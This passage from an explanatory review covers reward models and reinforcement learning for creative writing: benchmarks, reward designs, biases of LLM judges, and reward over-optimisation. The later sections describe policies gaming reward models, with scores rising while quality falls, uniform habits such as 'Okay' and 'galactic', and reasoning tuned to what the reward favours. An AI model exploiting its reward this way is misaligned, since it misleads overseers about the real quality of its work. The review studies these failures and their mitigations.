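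| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters, based on DeepSeek-Qwen | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1, 14 billion parameters, based on DeepSeek-Qwen | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters, based on Qwen2.5 | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Standard models do worse when the texts are matched because they learn to use any feature that predicts people's choices. In general preference data, a factual error or a missed instruction predicts the choice so well that a model can get most pairs right while learning little about style. When both texts are correct, correctness affects their scores equally and cancels out. The model's choice then depends on whatever else it has learned, which may have little to do with good prose. The LitBench reward model that favoured longer stories learned to use length in the same way. A direct test would be to add errors to some of the texts in WritingPreferenceBench and see whether the standard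 models' accuracy recovered.

The 52.7% average should be treated with some caution. One of the four standard models, AceMath, was designed for mathematics, and another, RM-Mistral, scored 62.6% in English, clearly above chance. The published results also list identical English scores for AceMath and a much larger model in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Ying and colleagues emphasise that accuracy varied widely between genres, with AceMath scoring only 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that category probably had only about 11 pairs. The pairs were also loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840.

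Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style may require reasoning in words. Their summary gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models in general, but that is the English score of the best one, a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. The other RM-R1 model of that size also reasons before judging and scored 25 points lower, so reasoning alone cannot explain the best model's score. LLM judges designed for reasoning did no better than other LLM judges.

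Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the generative reward model reached 68.3% accuracy, while a Bradley–Terry model of the same size reached 54.1%. In *LitBench*, Bradley–Terry and generative models both reached 78%, and adding written reasoning lowered the generative model's accuracy to 72%. Training may explain some of the difference. The *LitBench* model learned to reason by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations. The *Rewarding Creativity* model also began by imitating a stronger model, which brought it to 63.1%, but its developers then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts, which added another five points.

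Newer LLM judges do only slightly better on this test. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on 526 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs. The judges averaged about 58%, and giving them a rubric made no difference on average. Even newer models may do better.

When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, Kimi K2.6 also changed its verdict on 11% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62%. A judge that changes its verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets half a point for the pair. DeepSeek's overall accuracy of 58% therefore implies about 72% accuracy on the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Asking twice and discarding contradictory verdicts, as the developers of the storytelling model did, would leave fewer but better labels.

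### Why the percentages can't be compared

Published accuracies are a poor basis for ranking these reward models, partly because the level of chance differs between tests. Xia and colleagues asked for the best of four stories, so guessing gives 25%. A model that is right 75% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly picks each of the other three stories about 8% of the time. It is nine times as likely to pick the best story as any particular one of the others, which would correspond to 90% accuracy on pairs.

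A reward model's accuracy also depends on how hard the test pairs are. Stories with very different scores are easier to rank than close calls, as the rise from 55% to 80% agreement in the editing study illustrates. Researchers can therefore raise the same model's accuracy by discarding the hard pairs.

Tests differ most in whose judgement counts as correct. Fein and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained model on the five sets from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. It scored 47.8% on edited paragraphs and between 47% and 54% on three of the other sets. It did better only on pairs of human-written excerpts, which most resemble its training data, scoring 66.8%. Transfer was also poor in the other direction, with the model trained on edits scoring 24.0% on Xia and colleagues' test, about the same as guessing.

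Language models also helped to choose the correct answers in that test. Four of them scored the generated stories, and people checked the rankings or made their own when the models strongly disagreed. This may favour reward models that share the language models' preferences. For about 250 prompts, the correct answer was a human-written story, and the existing reward models did much worse on these because they tended to favour AI-written stories.

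### Do readers agree enough for a single score?

All these reward models rank stories on one scale from worse to better. One objection is that readers' tastes differ too much for such a scale to exist. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each judged 100 pairs of texts, and their preferences diverged. People also mean different things by creativity. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), researchers asked 68 readers how they had judged it. Twenty-one had looked at writing style and another 21 at how original or predictable the plot was.

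*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between experts and other readers. Writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight of these writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Agreement on writing quality had a kappa of 0.41 among the 28 writers and 0.08 among the general readers, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

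The two groups also had opposite preferences when the AI models worked from a prompt with examples. The reported odds imply that experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. The experts had written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own, they may have favoured a style they had all learned on similar courses. But both groups preferred the AI passages when the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the books of the author it was imitating.

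A reward model can learn from readers who disagree on some pairs, because random disagreements largely cancel out over many choices. If each reader has a 60% chance of picking the text that most readers prefer, a majority of five readers will pick it 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 will pick it 85% of the time. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) cites research that sets a minimum of five non-expert ratings per story for reliable judgements of creativity. The general readers in the study of imitated authors showed a clear preference as a group, even though any two of them agreed only slightly more often than chance.

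Training can average out this noise even with one label per pair, because the reward model learns patterns that recur across thousands of pairs. Suppose readers prefer one kind of ending 80% of the time, but a fifth of the labels are random. That ending will still win 74% of the comparisons, so the noise shrinks the difference in reward without reversing it. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers often disagreed about which continuation was happiest, but 5,000 of their choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people clearly preferred.

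Ying and colleagues kept only pairs on which most annotators agreed, so disagreement can't explain the poor results on WritingPreferenceBench either. The standard models failed to recognise preferences that trained readers shared, although eight hours of training with the same rubric had probably made those readers' judgments more similar.

Averaging works less well when the disagreement is systematic. A reward model trained on equal numbers of choices by the experts and the general readers would learn that the prompted AI passages win about 42% of the time. If it were trained only on the general readers' choices, it would learn that those passages win 57% of the time. More labels would make either estimate more precise but would not settle which group to please, so deciding whom to hire is partly deciding what counts as good writing.

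Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for patterns in the judgements of 101 people on 1,471 stories. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict preferences from 17 measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and changes in emotion. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the second, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes and the emotional course of the story. But each of the five sets of judgements they combined came from a single kind of reader, so some of the difference may reflect the stories and rating scales instead of expertise.

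If these groups are real, developers could train a separate reward model for each, or give one model information about the reader. *Rushes* records which choices came from the same player, which makes the second approach possible in principle, but it has only about five choices per player. Chung and colleagues collected far more choices from each person, but from only 60 people.

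## Does this training make models better writers?

A reward model that can pick the better of two stories won't necessarily help train a model to write better ones. Seven projects from 2025 and 2026 tested whether training against such rewards improves a model's writing, using open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Six trained models to write, and one trained models to comment on other people's stories. All used GRPO or a close variant. Where people read the results, they usually preferred the trained model's, but several of the largest reported gains are based on judgments by language models.

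### Turning opinions of stories into rewards

GRPO needs a score for every story in a group, but the better judges of writing compare two stories at a time. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to seven by picking one story from the group at random and comparing the others with it. A story that beats this reference gets an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1.

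A single round gives a crude score, because an unusually good reference makes nearly everything else look bad. Over many rounds, the luck evens out. With four stories, and the reference for each drawn from the other three every round, the best story always wins and averages +1. The second best beats two of the other three and averages +0.33, the third averages −0.33, and the worst averages −1. The averages preserve the ranking and take much less computation.

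*Writing-Zero* compares texts using a generative reward model that drafts criteria for the request, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. Jia and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 writing pairs from their company's preference data, starting with critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored the first text higher about 60% of the time, so they kept only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders.

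*Rewarding Creativity* adopts the random reference in its RLCS recipe. It also weights rewards by the model's uncertainty, measured by how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. When the reward model learns to judge pairs, confident wrong verdicts and uncertain right ones count 1.5 times as much as usual, while confident right verdicts count half as much. Training thus concentrates on confident mistakes and on successes that may be luck. The paper also credits the weighting with better stories, but it doesn't explain what a "correct" story would be, though presumably it is one that beats the reference.

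A story can be good without being what the user asked for. For very long texts, *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) averaged the advantages from three rewards, for length, format and quality, with the quality reward coming from a model trained on people's choices. If the user wants 3,000 words, a text of 2,700 to 3,300 words gets the full reward for length, and one of 1,350 words gets half. The format reward also penalises repetition, since a model could reach 3,000 words by writing the same paragraph repeatedly.

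Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, a 2026 conference paper from Tencent, object that a fixed mixture can still reinforce replies that break the rules. Suppose three replies have quality scores of 8, 8 and 3, and the second is over the word limit. A fixed penalty of 2 turns the scores into 8, 6 and 3. The average is 5.67, so training makes the overlong reply slightly more probable. RLMR calculates a new penalty for every group:

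penalty = (n × v + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of replies, k is the number that break a rule, v is the highest score among those k, S is the sum of all the scores, and γ is how far below the average the rule-breaking replies must end up. With γ = 1, the penalty in the example is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2, or 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, and the overlong reply becomes less probable because its score of 4 is below the new average of 5. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons provides the quality scores, and an LLM checks whether the replies follow the rules.

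Two projects used human stories in training. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to score stories with a rubric. The rubric adds points for six strengths, such as character depth, and subtracts points for ten faults, such as over-explanation. The researchers added one fault, overwrought language, after models trained on the strengths began to write purple prose.

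Each training group in POLARIS contains five stories by the model and one by a human. A language model inferred the prompt from the human story. The human story doesn't count towards the group's average, but it gets its own advantage, multiplied by a weight that rises to 0.4. If the model's stories average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the human story scores 0.50, the human story's advantage at the full weight is 0.4 × 0.20/0.05, or 1.6. This gives the model a better example to learn from even when its own stories all score about the same.

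In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator to distinguish human stories from the policy's, and kept training it as the policy changed. The policy's story received no reward unless an LLM judge preferred it to a human one. If the judge preferred it, the reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it.

This lowers the reward for overused features. Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone but 50% of the policy's do. An ideal discriminator given only the tone would assign an ominous story a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, of being human, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. A winning story's reward is then nearly four times as large if it isn't ominous. In practice, the discriminator used short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, because it relied heavily on length when given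 the full text.

In the seventh project, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to give feedback on stories instead of writing them. They defined good feedback as identifying the story's most serious problem, being specific to that story, and improving it if followed. They trained a separate reward model for each quality on people's ratings and used the average of their three scores as the reward.

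| Project | Model trained | Source of the reward | Main result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Qwen, 72 billion parameters | screenwriters' choices and LLM verdicts | beat the version trained only by imitation, 72.4% to 17.5% | people |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | LLM judge with a rubric | beat the starting model 67.5% of the time | two people |
| Liao and colleagues | several, 8 to 72 billion | people's choices and an LLM's rule check | beat training on quality alone in 45.5% of comparisons | people |
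| Stahl and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9 billion | people's ratings of feedback | feedback rated 3.69 out of 5, up from 3.55 | five people |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | people's choices, length and format | beat DeepSeek-R1 nearly 80% of the time | LLM |
| Damani and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | LLM judge and a discriminator | wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | LLM |
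| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | generative reward model | scores rose steadily during training | reward model |

### What human readers found

*Rewarding Creativity* reports the clearest gain. Annotators compared stories for 300 prompts, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had a 72.4% win rate over the imitation-trained version. This comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and the result is close to InstructGPT's 73% in the same kind of test. Annotators also preferred the model's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, by 59.1% to 25.4%, though here the model also had the benefit of about 30 billion tokens of extra training on stories.

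In further comparisons, the full version won 62.7% of the time against a version with a Bradley–Terry reward model and 58.9% of the time against a version without the uncertainty weights. The type of reward model therefore probably mattered at least as much as the weighting.

The model received the background, character profiles and a plot outline, and wrote the next part, which is a narrower task than writing a story from nothing. The training examples were short excerpts from novels, so the results mostly concern how well it executes a given plot. The developers also don't say who the annotators were. If they were the screenwriters whose choices trained the reward model, the result has the weakness that Ziegler and colleagues called "perilous". The source of those choices is also unclear, because the main text credits screenwriters but an appendix attributes the preference data largely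 to language models.

The human test of POLARIS was much smaller. Two people rated 60 texts by three models, which implies about 20 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, they preferred POLARIS to its starting model 67.5% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 55% to 80%. POLARIS was roughly even with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, at 51.2%.

Both raters gave top marks to one of the texts that weren't stories, a background section for a research paper on an online supermarket. They liked the fiction for its voice and texture but complained of jargon and contradictory details. One rater wrote that many of the puns in a story set in Osaka felt too "try hard".

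People compared RLMR's replies to 200 prompts with those of models trained in two other ways. They preferred RLMR's replies 45.5% of the time over those from training on quality alone, and 33.5% of the time over those from training on a fixed mixture of quality and rule-following. Many of the other comparisons were presumably ties. The paper's summary gives a win rate of 72.75% without explaining it. That figure equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining comparisons, which would be a fair way to count ties only if RLMR never lost. Because the comparisons left out the untrained model, they show which reward worked better but not how much the training improved the writing.

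Five people with experience in writing or editing rated the story feedback. The rating rose modestly, from 3.55 to 3.69 out of 5, but reached 4.01 when Stahl and colleagues rewarded only how much the advice would improve the story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted in the same way, scored 3.19. The raters were predicting whether the advice would help, and nobody revised a story to test those predictions.

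### Why a judge's approval proves less

A reward model favors some features that readers don't value, and repeated training pushes the policy toward them. Suppose training makes stories better by one point and also makes them longer, and the reward model adds two points for the extra length. Its scores rise by three. An LLM judge with the same bias toward length would also show a gain of three points, and one with half the bias would show two. Readers who don't care about length would notice a gain of only one. The more closely a judge's biases match the reward model's, the more it overstates the improvement. The biases can match because the judge and the reward model use the same model, training data or rubric.

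Stahl and colleagues' study shows the extreme case, in which researchers measure results with the reward models themselves. Across three collections of stories, the average score these models gave for identifying the most serious problem rose from 0.67 to 0.87 out of 1, but human ratings of the same quality barely changed, from 4.23 to 4.24 out of 5. Human raters scored the version rewarded only for useful suggestions higher on this quality, at 4.45.

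The model trained in *LongWriter-Zero* reached an Elo rating of about 1,400 in the paper's main test, compared with 947 for GPT-4o. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, from which Wu and colleagues had also built their quality reward model. When Rajendhran and colleagues later tested the trained model on stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it came last of 15 entries, just below an 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier LongWriter project that had learned by imitation. On another set of prompts, the two models swapped places at the bottom. The change of judge may not explain all of the difference in results, since Wu and colleagues trained on many kinds of writing and the later tests concentrated on fiction. But the model also tended to run far over the requested length and repeat itself, which its original rewards were supposed to prevent.

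POLARIS has a similar problem, because Gemini 3 Flash supplied the reward during training and also judged the pairwise comparisons afterwards. On the usual Elo scale, Gemini's ratings imply that POLARIS should beat its starting model 87% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 68% of the time. The two human raters' figures were 67.5% against the starting model and 51.2% against Qwen3.5-27B. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but in both cases Gemini favoured POLARIS more than the humans did, as expected. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS. This rules out a simple preference for its own writing, but Gemini could still prefer the qualities it had rewarded during training.

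Damani and colleagues separated the training judge from the test judge more carefully. They trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and tested with GPT-5.5, using a different prompt, and the improvement from 2% to 22% persisted. But GPT-5.5 slightly preferred a version trained only on the judge's verdicts, without the discriminator. GPT-5.5 itself labeled more than half of that version's stories as ominous in tone, compared with 10% of human stories. It also labeled about 30% as overwritten or too descriptive, a fault it found in almost none of the other models' stories. Judges from different companies can evidently be biased toward the same kind of prose.

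One of Liao and colleagues' tests doesn't depend on anyone's taste, because a program can check whether a reply follows instructions such as using a given keyword. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on quality alone lowered its accuracy on this test from 83.4% to 80.4%, while RLMR raised it to 86.7%. An LLM judge also scored RLMR's writing higher, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 7.1.

The choice of starting model can matter more than any of these refinements. Liao and colleagues had human experts choose the best of six strong models' replies, then had an LLM judge compare their own models' writing with it. RLMR raised the 32-billion-parameter model's win rate from 3.9% to 11.6%. Qwen3-8B, a newer model a quarter of the size, reached 26.6% with the simpler fixed mixture of rewards and 31.7% with RLMR.

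### Imitating good writers

Rajendhran and colleagues found that training a model to imitate human stories, which seems simpler than reinforcement learning, lowered its score on their rubric. They used the same 1,388 stories, taken from 100 anthologies, that they used for POLARIS. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the model's score fell from 18.5 to −60.6, and its stories ran far too long and became incoherent. A model trained by reinforcement learning without human stories scored 49.7, and adding them to the groups raised this to 52.1. The gain was larger when the prompt asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, with the score rising from 37.7 to 44.1. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

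Damani and colleagues also found that imitation made stories worse. Their model learned from 25,000 popular Reddit stories and picked up their surface style, but its own stories became incoherent and repetitive. A model practices recovering from its own mistakes during reinforcement learning, but not during imitation, where it only continues text that a person wrote.

Yet the best evidence that AI prose can please expert readers comes from training a model to imitate particular authors. In a 2025 study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, expert writers usually rejected AI imitations of well-known authors, but preferred them once the researchers had fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's books. This fine-tuning used no reward model or preference pairs.

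Several differences may explain why imitation worked there and failed elsewhere. ChatGPT is a much stronger model than an 8- or 9-billion-parameter one, and it had already been through RLHF. Each fine-tuned version learned the habits of one author, while the POLARIS stories came from 431 authors. The passages were also short, which left less room for errors to build up. The study shows that a capable model can write convincing passages in an author's style, but not that it could keep this up for a whole novel or develop a style of its own.

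Imitation and reinforcement learning can also be combined. RLCS fine-tuned its model on excerpts from novels before reinforcement learning, then kept imitation as part of the training objective throughout.

### How the leading models compare with human writers

Companies release models faster than researchers can recruit readers, and there is little public evidence of how people rate fiction by models released in the second half of 2026. Most recent comparisons rely on LLM judges. *POLARIS*, by Rajendhran and colleagues, contains one of the most useful because it includes human stories from published anthologies alongside stories by four leading models of early 2026.

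Gemini 3 Flash compared the stories in pairs. GPT-5.4's stories ranked first, with a rating that implies they would beat the human stories about 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's stories were level with the human ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were somewhat behind. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 scored each story on the POLARIS rubric, and the result depended on length.

| Score on the rubric, by requested length | 1,000–4,000 words | 4,000–8,000 words | 8,000–12,000 words |
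|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 68.1 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 52.7 |

The human stories stayed as good as they got longer, while the models' scores fell. On a different rubric, though, GPT-5.4 scored 77.0 and the human writers 77.1 at the longest lengths. The models' difficulty with long stories may therefore depend partly on which faults a rubric penalises.

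These scores are biased in both directions. GPT-5.4 was grading its own work in the table above. The human stories had an advantage too, because the researchers had a language model write each prompt to fit an existing human story. General-purpose LLM judges are only slightly better than chance at picking which of two competent texts people prefer, so a lead of 65% according to such a judge is weak evidence of what readers would choose.

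Some benchmarks also no longer distinguish between the best models. On the literature and arts section of WritingBench, a common test scored by an LLM judge, all four models scored between 9.1 and 9.5 out of 10. Even a score of 9.5 is weak evidence that anyone would choose to read the story.

### Is AI prose getting worse?

In *Requests for Startups*, Y Combinator's list of companies it would like to fund, Jared Friedman claims that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at code and mathematics. He says the newest models sound "more robotic" than those of 2024 and 2025, and blames the rewards that make them good at code. Friedman gives no evidence, and he is writing to encourage founders to build a competing product.

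The complaint resonated with Fogarty (2026), who reprinted it in November in a newsletter, *Is AI getting worse at writing?* Fogarty also cites a count showing that successive ChatGPT models used "I'd" increasingly often in answers to the same 1,500 prompts. The models' style is clearly changing, but a count of one word can't show that it is getting worse.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) report the most careful test of a related complaint, that AI text has become hard to follow. They counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading, such as long strings of nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living one (a conversation "eating its own tail"). They compared chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models with human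 writing of roughly similar kinds.

All nine models used more rare word combinations and more of these lifeless subjects than people did. Most also used longer strings of nouns and put more distance between related words. To check whether the topics were responsible, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Many of the difficult constructions became rarer, so the models could have made the same points more simply. Translation's tendency to favour common wording, whoever the writer is, can't fully explain this, because text from older Llama models changed much less.

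Clark and colleagues suspect that training with checkable rewards, more than RLHF, leads models to use difficult constructions. A reward for correct answers gives a model no incentive to write readably, and a limit on length encourages it to pack more into each sentence. Human feedback, by contrast, tends to favour longer replies. In the Olmo family of open models, these constructions were more common in the instruction-trained model than in the base model, and most common in the reasoning model.

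To test this, researchers used GRPO to train a small model to describe events in a sentence, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty, the model left out the optional word "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people include or omit it depending on the context. The model also left it out of phrases it hadn't trained on, such as "sure that". Of four unrelated constructions, only one changed, and only without the KL penalty. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce compressed prose, but not that this is what happened to the commercial models.

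This gives Friedman's explanation some support, but it doesn't establish the decline. The study didn't test readers, so it measured features that usually make text harder to read, not how well anyone understood it. It also left out the leading models of 2024 and 2025, whose writing Friedman prefers. And it provides little evidence about fiction, where readers may enjoy an unusual word pair or a house that remembers its owners.

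The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower measures of difficulty than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight of them. The newer model is presumably no worse at code, so developers may be able to avoid the trade-off that Friedman calls structural.

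## What goes wrong when the reward is pushed too far?

Over-optimisation happens because a reward model predicts people's choices well only for replies like those in its training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such replies and towards whatever scores highest, including replies the reward model overrates. Meta had this problem with version 12 of its AI characters and with the chatbot that kept saying "bye".

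Some of the shortfall comes from random error in the reward model's scores. Suppose that each score is a reply's true quality plus a random error, and that both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. A reply that scores 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better than average, because the other point comes from error. Training on these scores would raise quality by half as much as it raises the scores, but more training would still help. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this case to show that random error of this kind can't make quality fall.

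Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the replies become more unusual. If the longer answers in the training data were usually better, the reward model may learn that extra length always helps. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers, well beyond any in the reward model's training data and past the point where readers benefit. Gao and colleagues had seen models do this in other experiments with InstructGPT's training setup.

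### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, were the first to measure over-optimisation systematically. Collecting enough human judgments to detect small differences at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on labellers' choices. They treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and on those labels they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

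The true reward rose and then fell, both for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the results closely fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how fast the true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors lower it later. Both are constants fitted to the measurements, with different values for the two methods. This β is not the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty.

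For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of samples, n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses the example values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these constants, 16 samples bring 90% of the possible gain. A developer would have to sample thousands of replies to lose much of that gain, and millions before the chosen reply was no better than the first one sampled. Best-of-n with a handful of samples, as in Chai's app, is therefore fairly safe. The researchers settled on the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

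Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the replies and to over-optimise them. An amount of divergence that is too much for one method may therefore be harmless for the other. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same reward score.

Reward models were harder to exploit when they were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model of any size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

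Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out labellers' mistakes. Its large reward model was right by definition, whereas human labellers sometimes choose a reply that only appears to be what they want. A policy can exploit these mistakes even if a reward model predicts the labellers' choices perfectly.

### The same problem in DPO

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two closely related methods to train models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

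The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. When the KL penalty was weak, the models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models deteriorated soonest. Discouraging long summaries did not prevent the decline. The researchers found similar trends when they trained on Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies, so the problem isn't limited to summaries.

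The cause is that the DPO loss doesn't determine how much total probability the policy gives to the replies in the data. Suppose that the data contain only two replies to a prompt, A and B, that half of the labellers prefer each, and that the reference model writes them equally often. The loss is lowest whenever the policy also makes A and B equally likely, whether each has a probability of 50% or 1%. In the second case, the other 98% could go to replies that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues observed this drift in a small simulation, where both replies in the training pair became less likely while some unseen sequences became much more likely.

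Developers can't easily see this from the training statistics. Neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was closely related to how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

Baldo and colleagues studied over-optimisation in a counselling chatbot and a story writer. For the chatbot, they used their reward model trained on psychologists' annotations, and for the story writer, one trained on LitBench's Reddit votes. They started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fully trained open model, and trained it further for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote 16 replies to each of 32 prompts.

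Two separate benchmarks tracked quality. In MindEval, the model talks with 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and an LLM judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on qualities such as clinical competence and ethical conduct. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, an LLM judge rates 96 stories on 22 criteria for a score out of 100. The open model GLM 5.2 was the judge in both and also played the patients.

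The reward scores kept rising throughout training, but the counselling benchmark score reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step. The writing benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

The replies also became much more uniform. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Such habits are hard to detect with a reward model that scores each text on its own, because there is nothing wrong with a single reply that begins with "Okay" or a single story about a galactic empire.

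Some of these habits spread to the reasoning the policy wrote before its answer, although the reward model scored only the answer. The share of story-writing plans that named the forum r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%. Training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer it leads to, and thinking about the forum may have helped the policy write what the forum's readers vote for. If so, the policy had learned something true about its reward while its stories were getting worse by the benchmark's standards.

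### Staying close and stopping early

The standard defence is the KL penalty, which prevents the worst outcomes, such as the strings of repeated words that Ziegler and colleagues reported. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had little benefit over a shorter training run. Policies trained with and without it had about the same true reward at any given divergence from the initial model, and the penalty only made policies settle at a smaller divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

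The penalty also discourages all movement away from the reference model, whether helpful or harmful. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers want the policy to move away wherever they can be confident that this improves it. A strong penalty prevents some of those improvements along with the errors.

Baldo and colleagues could have avoided the whole decline by stopping training when quality peaked. But the reward score keeps rising past that point, so developers need a second measure of quality to detect the peak, such as new human comparisons or an A/B test. These take time and money.

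The amount of preference data gives a rough idea of how far it is worth going. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised case, in which the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning treats training as a search for the best reply in a large collection. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of log m, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M replies. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further can't help, because the data can't show which replies are better. On this account, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of further movement.

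To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest true reward. This reward followed the predicted curve closely, even when noise changed a third of the labels. A 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only about 40%. A curve based on log M fitted about as well in some cases, so the exact shape is uncertain, although returns clearly diminish steeply. The researchers haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

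### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, examined how much the mistakes differ. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting point and the sample of text they saw, then turned each into five reward models using the same preference data. One test used crowdworkers' choices from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset.

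The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when picking the best of 16 replies, two reward models built from different language models chose different replies more than half the time. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, as the policy's output moved away from the training data. Accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will score the unusual replies that training produces.

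The researchers then combined five reward models, in some cases subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the average. If all five give a reply a score of 1, its final score is also 1. If four give it 2 and one gives it −3, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2, so the final score is −1. The policy therefore gains little from a reply that exploits the errors of only some of the models.

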